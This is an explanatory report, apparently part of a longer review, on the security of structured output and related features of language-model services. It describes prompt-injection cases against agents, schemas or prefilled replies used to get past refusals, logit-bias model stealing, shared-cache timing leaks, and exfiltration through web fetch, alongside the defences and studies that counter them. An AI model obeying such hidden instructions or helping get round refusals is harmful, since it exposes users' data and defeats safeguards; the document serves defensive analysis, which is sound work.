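| Schema author | What they could affect on the server | What they could affect in the model | Which checks apply |
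|---|---|---|---|
| The application's developer | Accidental crashes or slow compilation | Accuracy, through poorly chosen field names | Test the schema and its wording again after each change of model or engine |
| A user who names fields in an application | Compilation time and cache space, if the number of fields is unlimited | Values, through instructions in the names | Limit the number and length of names, and use neutral names in the enforced schema |
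| A caller who sends a complete schema | Availability for everyone who shares the server | Harmful answers, if the schema excludes refusals | Limit size, depth, time and cache space, isolate the compiler, and check the prompt, schema and output for harmful content |
| The maker of a connected tool | Availability, if the application submits the tool's schema for strict enforcement | Choice of tools and arguments, including private data | Review the definition, block unreviewed changes, restrict the tool's access to data, and show the user important calls |

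## Can constrained output make a system safer?

Constrained output can make a system safer by limiting what an attacker can pass through the model. If a model reads untrusted text but can return only one of a few labels, an instruction hidden in the text can't reach the rest of the system, but the attacker can still make the model pick the wrong label. A format with room for free text, database queries or commands gives much less protection.

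### An email sorter with four labels

Suppose a company uses a model to sort incoming email into invoices, complaints, sales enquiries and everything else. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. A model that could send email might follow it. But this model can only return one of four labels, which an ordinary program uses to move the email to the matching folder, so the instruction can't cause the list to be sent.

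A choice among four labels carries at most 2 bits of information per email. A 100-character instruction takes about 475 bits in a simple code for lower-case letters and spaces. An attacker would need roughly 240 emails to encode it in labels, and the instruction would have no effect unless another part of the system turned the labels back into text.

Two bits are still enough to choose the wrong label, and the harm depends on what the program does with that label. A complaint filed under "everything else" may go unanswered. If the company automatically pays whatever arrives in the invoice folder, one wrong label can cost it money.

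The sorter can also leak information if it has access to private data and the attacker can see which label it chose, for example because each label triggers a different automatic reply. At 2 bits per email, a four-digit code could leak in seven emails. The company can prevent this by giving the sorter only the email.

The program could also enforce the list without a mask, by letting the model write freely and rejecting any reply that isn't one of the four labels. This blocks the hidden instruction just as well, and an unexpected reply would warn the company of a possible attack. With a mask, the company would see only an ordinary-looking label. The mask is more reliable, though, because every email gets a label without a retry.

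Free text can also bypass the labels, because a refusal that overrides the schema may repeat parts of the email. If the program passes that text to another model, it could pass on the hidden instruction too. The program should send a fixed error code instead. It should also delete any reasoning field the developer added to improve accuracy, and it must not send the original email with the label to a model that can take actions.

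### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents. Its principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs, and the table shows how each one works and what an attacker can still do.

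| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the user's request, but not through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
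| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Change the text that the second model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads outside data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

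The email sorter is a simple case of map-reduce. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only true or false. A hostile file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the models judge other files or where the agent sends the email. An attacker who can plant a file could get the same result by planting a fake invoice.

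In one example, a medical chatbot uses constrained decoding to summarise the patient's symptoms as a structured object with no open-ended text, which leaves no room for an instruction from the patient. This works only if the symptoms fit a rigid format.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications but don't measure how well the designs perform. They also doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current language models, so they recommend agents built for particular applications. Developers can choose the restrictions more easily when they know what the agent has to do.

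### Testing restricted data types

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on three agents. In each, one model read the untrusted text and another chose the actions. The first model could pass the second only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The researchers enforced these types with providers' structured-output features.

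The shopping agent uses product reviews, which anyone can write. A reader component scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The agent sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review has little influence if there are several honest ones.

The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The reader turns the other person's messages into a list of predefined time slots. It can also store a description of the meeting, which the software copies into the calendar without showing it to the model that chooses the actions.

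The third agent fixes software bugs. Its reader turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the fix's scope and a list of file and line numbers for suspicious code. A planner without access to the report writes three possible plans. A judge then reads the report and returns only the number of the best plan, which is less than 2 bits of information.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Successful attacks, undefended → defended |
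|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The defence did not reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where the agent needs little more than ratings and times. In bug fixing, the agent made about a third fewer successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which matter for the repair but don't fit into numbers and categories. They also had to test extensively to find a workable format for the bug-fixing agent.

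The zeros are limited evidence because each agent faced only one fixed attack text. The design provides stronger evidence because it prevents that text from reaching the model that acts. However, the design's definition of prompt injection excludes deception, so a false bug report could still send the agent to the wrong file, and a dishonest review could still get a high score.

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain an instruction. This is true of a rating from 0 to 10, but a whole number with no size limit can encode any text, at about 3.3 bits per digit. A model would have to decode that text before it could do harm, which is unlikely but possible. The researchers cap the length of lists because they recognise the same risk there, and numbers need a cap too. If the provider doesn't enforce numerical limits, the developer can list the eleven permitted ratings as separate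 values.

Some of the same researchers later tried to recover the lost performance. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that explores untrusted data with one that acts. The explorer sees what the acting agent has done so far and sends it only compact hints about the next step. The researchers report that this prevented prompt injection while keeping task completion high on two benchmarks. Even a compact hint can be an instruction, so the protection depends on what the hints may contain.

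### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses the code-then-execute design. A model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task before it sees any outside data. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user wants to send today's schedule to a manager. The program reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to an address fixed in the program. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add a step or change the recipient.

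CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks that origin against security policies before a tool uses the value. For example, a policy could stop the program from sending private calendar entries to someone outside the company.

CaMeL depends on schemas as well. The model writes a program to process tool results it hasn't seen, so it needs their format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. The researchers had to add it before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of the tasks. They consider this a modest, one-time effort.

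CaMeL's larger drawback is that it can't complete some tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks with and without hidden attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| SecureClaw | A low rate, but not zero | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

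CaMeL was the most secure system in the comparison, but it completed about half as many ordinary tasks as SecureClaw. The result comes from SecureClaw's developers, who had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, so it may understate what CaMeL can do.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents another rival called RANDORI, suggests that the policies cause much of the loss. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL did about as well as RANDORI when it ran without policies, but with them it succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts, about half RANDORI's rate. TypeGuard, a different system with comparable policies, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 of the same tasks.

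Some of this loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent needs an amount and an account number from text that an attacker may have written. A strict policy blocks the payment, and a lenient one lets the attacker choose the account. Restricting the values to numbers doesn't help, because the attacker's account number is also a valid number. The user could approve the payment after seeing both values, but this gives up some automation.

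### Blocking invented package names

Besides limiting what untrusted text can do, as in the designs above, a constraint can prevent mistakes that attackers exploit. Programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names, and anyone who follows the recommendation installs that code. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 19.7% of the packages recommended by 16 models were invented.

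The PackMonitor system lets the model write freely until it begins a command to install Python packages. A mask then limits the package name to the 706,618 entries on PyPI, the main Python package index. For example, the mask prevents a model from completing "google-protobuf", which resembles a real name used inside Python programs but isn't in the index.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of recommended packages that the models invented. "Best alternative" is the lowest rate achieved by looking up valid names for the prompt, asking the model to check its own answer, or both.

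| Model | Unmodified | Best alternative | PackMonitor | Generation time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 0% | 1.13 times |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 1.30% | 0% | 1.24 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 1.95% | 0% | 1.07 times |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 3.93% | 0% | 1.28 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 4.22% | 0% | 1.08 times |

When the software rebuilt the compiled list for every request instead of saving it, generation took between 2.8 and 6.2 times as long as normal.

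Retraining was less effective and did more damage. On another benchmark, it cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the share of ordinary programming problems the model solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor didn't change that share for any model, as expected, because those problems rarely call for an installation command and the mask is active only in such commands.

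The mask blocks every package name that isn't on the list, so the counts of invented names had to be zero. Those zeros don't show that the recommended packages were the right ones. A model that starts to write an invented name has to finish with a real one, which may belong to an unrelated package. Liu and colleagues counted the invented names but didn't measure how often the replacements suited the task.

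The list also limits the security benefit. Once an attacker registers an invented name on PyPI, the next update of the list will include it. An old list would exclude that name but also block legitimate new packages. A company would be safer with its own list of reviewed packages, which PackMonitor supports. The developers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the list and that they tested only installation commands in chat. An agent can also add packages through configuration files, which the current version doesn't monitor.

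### Making forbidden actions impossible to write

Rémi Louf, who co-wrote the paper behind Outlines, argues in a talk that the same approach could apply to an agent's actions. According to the talk's abstract, ai-PULSE's *From Valid Output to Bounded Actions*, the format could change as the agent works, removing tools it may not call and limiting the arguments to those allowed at that moment. This would amount to "making forbidden actions unrepresentable".

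For example, while a refund agent serves one customer, the grammar could list only that customer's order numbers. A hidden instruction to refund someone else's order would fail, however persuasive it was, because the model couldn't write that order's number. The software would have to build the list from the company's own records. If it took the order numbers from the customer's message, the attacker could add one.

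The argument is sound for rules that a grammar can express, but it doesn't show that the mask is safer than an ordinary permission check. A program that compares the order number with the customer's account before paying would block the same refund. It would also catch a forbidden call that reached the payment system by another route. The mask avoids a failed attempt, but if the grammar doesn't include a value for declining, the agent may refund the wrong order from the customer's account.

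Louf is also chief executive of .txt, which sells structured-generation technology, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The abstract gives no measurements of how well it works.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for safety rules that uses the permission-check approach. The model writes its proposed action without constrained decoding, and the software checks the action before carrying it out. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In one example, the software asks the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a verified family member. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider.

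Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 25 types of risky programming request. Its rules flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. Their headline figure of over 90% is consistent with leaving out two types for which no program contained the fault. They also reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run that they judged harmless. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules may work less well on unfamiliar ones. In a separate test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a small set of examples, and these caught 87% of the risky programs the model hadn't seen.

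In tests with a household robot agent, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One hazardous task was to pour water onto a laptop, and its safe counterpart was to pour water onto a houseplant. The final command was "pour" in both cases, so a fixed grammar that allowed the command would have allowed the accident. A rule that prevents it has to take into account what the water would land on. A grammar that changed at every step could also use that information, but it is difficult to work out, whether the software applies the rule before or after the model writes the command.

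### Harmful content in valid output

A format blocks only the content that its rules exclude. A grammar for database queries accepts a request to delete a table because the query is valid. NVIDIA, whose Bash grammars helped small models write valid commands, warns that matching the grammar doesn't prove a command is safe. A correctly written command can still delete far more files than the user intended.

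The free-text fields in a record carry a similar risk. The customer's name in the contact record can be any string, including code that a web browser would run if the application put it on a page unchanged. These fields can also contain instructions for the next model that reads the record. The designs described above don't cover text from every source either, because a tool description written by a third party goes directly to the model that chooses the actions.

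OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, therefore advises developers to treat a model like any other user and check what it sends to the rest of the system. The right precaution depends on where the output goes:

- **Web pages:** The application should encode the text so that the browser displays it and doesn't run it.
- **Databases:** The application should send the query and the values separately, so that the database can't mistake a value for part of the query. This protects a query that the developer wrote. If the model writes the whole query, the application also needs a database account with limited rights, such as one that can only read certain tables.
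- **Commands:** OWASP warns against passing model output directly to the system that runs commands. A safer application offers a few fixed operations and checks each argument. It can also run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to important files.

When a model's output always parses, developers might remove the code that inspects it before use. Some of that code may have been catching harmful values as well as syntax errors. This risk is plausible, but showing how common it is would take a study of real applications. Developers who turn on schema enforcement can keep the checks on content and drop only the repairs for malformed output.

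Formatted output can also expose data that a model would withhold in prose. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test by the firm Quarkslab in which a request for a data format led a customer-support assistant to disclose internal data. The request was made through ordinary chat, without token masking. El Yadini recommends filtering the output before it reaches the user.

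## Do features built for reliability generally create new attack surfaces?

Features built for reliability or speed often create new attack surfaces, but the added risk depends on who can use them and what they affect. Access to token probabilities once let researchers recover part of a commercial model, and shared caches could reveal what other customers had sent. Letting callers write the start of a reply can help them get past a refusal. Other features, such as strict parsing, remove more weaknesses than they add. There are too few documented cases to tell whether such features more often increase or reduce the overall risk.

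### Token probabilities and token bias

The logit bias setting lets a caller raise or lower a token's score before sampling. OpenAI's version accepted up to 300 tokens and values from −100 to 100. A very low value effectively blocks a token, so developers could use the setting for constrained generation. Another setting, logprobs, returns the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which a program can use to measure how strongly the model favoured its answer.

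Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these two settings also revealed part of the model. In its last step, a language model computes the scores for the whole vocabulary with one multiplication:

z = W · g

Here g is a list of h numbers the model computes from the text so far, W is the model's last layer, and z is the list of scores for the l tokens in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than l, once someone has the score lists for enough prompts, the list for any further prompt is a linear combination of the earlier ones. The number of linearly independent lists equals h, and a standard matrix calculation then gives W, up to an unknown linear transformation.

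The services returned only a few probabilities at a time, but attackers could use the bias setting to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. The table gives the cost for four of them.

| Model | Finding h | Recovering W |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

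OpenAI confirmed that the values of h were correct. For the GPT-3.5 models, the researchers estimated the cost of recovering W but didn't recover it, to protect the models.

W is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model the researchers also tested, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so W contains about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Their result matters more as a warning, because nobody had previously extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model.

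OpenAI and Google both changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't specify which changes each company made, but they compare several options. Forbidding requests that use both settings wouldn't stop the attack, but would make it about ten times as expensive. Even if a service returned only the top token's probability and allowed only two bias values, an attacker could recover the scores, though less precisely.

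"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" argues that replacing logit bias with a list of blocked tokens would prevent the attack it describes. Such a list works like the mask in constrained decoding, because it allows or blocks a token but can't adjust its score by a chosen amount. The mask therefore gives a caller less information about the model than logit bias did.

Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings, such as temperature, could leak the scores. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. Anthropic gives no reason there, so the change may be unrelated to this risk.

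### Prompt caching

Prompt caching lets a server reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with the same text as a previous one, so the server starts its answer sooner. Caching doesn't change the model's output, but if customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account sent a prompt, and another then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it. The researchers compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a provider as caching only if such a difference would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times.

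The tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI's was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The chat models GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic, each shared a cache only within an organisation. The tests didn't detect prompt caching at DeepSeek, which had announced it, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider had no cache.

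A single response time, measured by the caller, was a useful but imperfect clue. It scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The researchers knew the text they were looking for, so their results show that an attacker could confirm a guess about another customer's prompt, but not that an attacker could read an unknown one.

The timing was also evidence that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without looking at later ones, a design OpenAI hadn't disclosed. A server can reuse its work on the start of one prompt for another with a different ending only if the model has this design.

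Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. These changes reduced the risk while keeping caching available. If each user has a separate cache, a fast response reveals only that user's own earlier prompts. A cache shared within an organisation leaves a smaller risk. For example, an employee could test guesses about what the chief executive had asked.

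Providers have continued to encourage caching. On Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic charges 2.5% of the normal input price for text read from the cache.

Grammar engines also cache the grammars they compile, and a cache shared between customers could leak in the same way. A schema that the server had already compiled would start faster, and with an engine as slow as PSC the difference could be half a minute. Gu and colleagues tested prompts rather than schemas, so this risk is an inference from how the caches work. A separate grammar cache for each customer would prevent it.

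### Writing the start of the reply

Prefilling lets a developer write the first words of a model's reply, which the model then continues. The main example in an earlier Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, is an opening curly bracket, which makes Claude skip its introduction and go straight to the JSON. Prefilling was a simple way to get structured output before schema enforcement was available. It doesn't guarantee the format, because the model can still make a mistake later in the reply.

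Prefilling, which sets the first tokens of a model's reply, can also make safety training less effective, as Qi and colleagues found in small models. Their result doesn't measure the risk for Claude, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers used prefilling to avoid unnecessary refusals, and it may also get past justified ones.

Anthropic removed prefilling from Claude Opus 4.6, which it launched on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends the restriction to all Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models. These models return an error if the request ends with a partly written reply. Developers can still include replies elsewhere in the conversation, and older models still accept prefilling.

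Anthropic says it removed prefilling because newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it, and its explanation doesn't mention security. The removal closes off one way to influence refusals, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic removed the feature for that reason.

Anthropic recommends that developers who used prefilling to get JSON switch to structured outputs or just ask for the format. A schema gives the caller less freedom than prefilling because the reply has to begin with JSON rather than any text the caller chooses. The caller can still influence the reply through field names, which can act as instructions.

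Anthropic later removed another control, forced tool use, from some models. It made the model call a tool instead of answering in text, which also prevented the model from refusing in a sentence. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped accepting it on 1 September 2026, and Opus 5.5 did the same three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can still enforce the format of a tool call, but they must use the prompt to tell the model when to make one. Anthropic gives no reason for this change either. The change shows that a provider can guarantee the format of a call without forcing the model to make it.

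### Does every added control widen the attack surface?

An attack surface is the set of points at which someone can try to make a system misbehave. Each new setting adds such a point, so the view that any new setting makes a system easier to attack is almost true by definition. That view becomes more interesting when combined with the claim that designers can't reliably predict which settings will be dangerous.

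The token-probability case supports that claim. Carlini and colleagues describe logit bias and logprobs as "seemingly-innocuous", and both OpenAI and Google offered them before anyone showed what they revealed. Providers should therefore leave out controls that few customers need and remove old ones when something better replaces them.

However, the number of points of attack is a poor measure of the harm each one allows. The email sorter described earlier gains a grammar engine, which may have flaws, but limiting the sorter's output to four labels prevents a hidden instruction from reaching the rest of the system. A count of attack points would include the engine but not the much larger number of outputs that the labels rule out.

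The opposing view is that a feature is dangerous only under particular conditions, so changing those conditions can make it safe. Prompt caching is the best evidence, because it can leak information between customers only if they share a cache. Schema enforcement also fits, since adding a refusal branch to the schema can let the model refuse where the format would otherwise prevent it.

This view can make the danger sound rarer than it is. Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them had the unsafe condition. Such conditions may also become obvious only after someone has found an attack, and changing them doesn't always solve the problem, as the partial restrictions on token probabilities show.

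### Features that remove more weaknesses than they add

Strict parsing can make ordinary software both more reliable and more secure. Suppose a payment request in JSON lists the amount twice, first as 10 and then as 10,000. Many parsers accept a repeated field and silently keep only one of its values, so one program may check the first amount against a spending limit while another pays the second. A strict parser rejects the request, which gives the developer more predictable data and removes one way for an attacker to avoid the limit.

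The strict parser rejects some legitimate but carelessly formatted requests, and it may have flaws of its own. But the payment system needs a parser anyway, and a strict one gives outsiders fewer ways to make it misinterpret input.

Memory-safe programming languages are another example. Programs written in C or C++ can contain buffer overflows like the one in llama.cpp. Java and, by default, Rust check for these overflows and stop the program before it overwrites other data. An attacker may still be able to interrupt the service, but can no longer use the overflow for the more serious attack of overwriting data. Most of the other grammar-engine flaws came from causes that can occur in any language, such as endless recursion or missing time limits, so this protection is limited.

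Both features restrict things that no security measure depends on. A payment system's defences don't depend on allowing contradictory amounts, and a program has no legitimate reason to overwrite memory it hasn't reserved. An output schema is different because it limits the model's freedom to choose its reply, which a model normally relies on to refuse a request.

### A four-question test

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a new feature:

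1. **Who holds the new control?** A setting that only the developer can change is less dangerous than one open to every caller. For a feature with no setting, such as a cache, the question is who can observe its effects.
2. **Did an existing protection depend on the freedom it removes?** Refusals, for example, depend on the model's freedom to choose its first words.
3. **Does it reveal or share state?** State here means information that the system holds, such as the model's parameters or another customer's prompt.
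4. **Did anyone test safety with it switched on?** A test in ordinary chat doesn't count if the feature changes how the model answers.

If outsiders can use or observe a feature and the answer to the second or third question is yes, a reasonable rule is to restrict the feature or test it thoroughly before launch. The answer to the fourth question shows how much of the assessment rests on evidence.

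| Feature | Who can use or observe it? | Did a protection depend on the freedom removed? | Does it reveal or share state? | Published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities with bias | Any caller | Possibly, because a bias can suppress the first words of a refusal | Yes, part of the model | Carlini and colleagues tested the leak, but not refusals |
| Cache shared by all customers | Any caller who measures response times | No | Yes, other customers' prompts | Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers |
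| Prefilled reply | Any caller | Yes, refusals | No | Qi and colleagues tested small open models |
| Schema written by the caller | Any caller | Yes, unless refusals can bypass the schema | Possibly, through a shared grammar cache | The CodeShield study tested code grammars |
| Four labels chosen by the developer | The developer sets them, but outsiders can influence the choice | Very little, if one label is harmless | Only if the model has private data and outsiders can see the label | Jacob and colleagues tested similar designs |
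| Strict parser | The developer | No | No | Depends on the parser |

The rule flags the first four features but not the strict parser. It also doesn't flag the email sorter if the model has no private data. The sorter and a caller's own schema both use constrained decoding, so the rule has to be applied to how an application uses a feature, not to the feature alone.

Because the questions come from these cases, the results in the table don't show that the test works. A fairer trial would use a feature that wasn't used to write the questions, such as the web fetch tool in Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, which lets an agent read web pages. The agent chooses the address, a hidden instruction can influence that choice, and the address can carry private data to whoever runs the website. The answers to the first and third questions would have identified the tool as a risk.

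Anthropic did give a security reason for restricting its web fetch tool. Since 7 October 2026, the tool has fetched only addresses that appeared earlier in the session in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that this reduces the risk of data exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outsider. Addresses that appear only in Claude's own output aren't allowed, so the agent can't make one up to carry data, though its choice between permitted addresses could still reveal a little. The test gives the right warning here, but one success is weak support, and web fetch gives an agent information rather than making its output more reliable.

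### Where the test fails

The test doesn't measure severity. It flags both the recovery of a model's last layer, which had no immediate practical consequences, and the use of a code grammar to get malicious programs from a model. A provider with limited time would still have to decide which problem to address first.

Reviewing features one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Logit bias and logprobs were much more useful to an attacker together than separately, so a provider has to review pairs of features as well. A service with 20 optional settings has 190 pairs, and some problems may appear only when three or more settings are combined. Testing every combination is impractical, which is a good reason to offer fewer settings.

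Programming errors are another gap. An invalid schema could crash vLLM because of poor error handling, a flaw no one could have predicted from the purpose of schemas. The first question still helps identify who could trigger such a crash, but finding the error takes ordinary software testing.

The rule also assumes that the danger comes from outsiders, but the models in Usman's tests invented answers without anyone attacking them. The second question reveals this problem because the models could answer honestly only if they were free to say that there was no evidence. A developer should therefore take a yes to that question seriously even when no outsider can use the feature.

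The larger difficulty is that the known cases can't show what share of reliability features create serious weaknesses. Researchers publish a paper when they find a leak or a bypass, but rarely when a new setting turns out to be harmless. To estimate the share, someone would have to list every feature that several providers launched over a given period and check which ones later needed a security fix. Even that count would miss undiscovered weaknesses, and changes such as the end of prefilling would be hard to classify unless the provider gave a reason.
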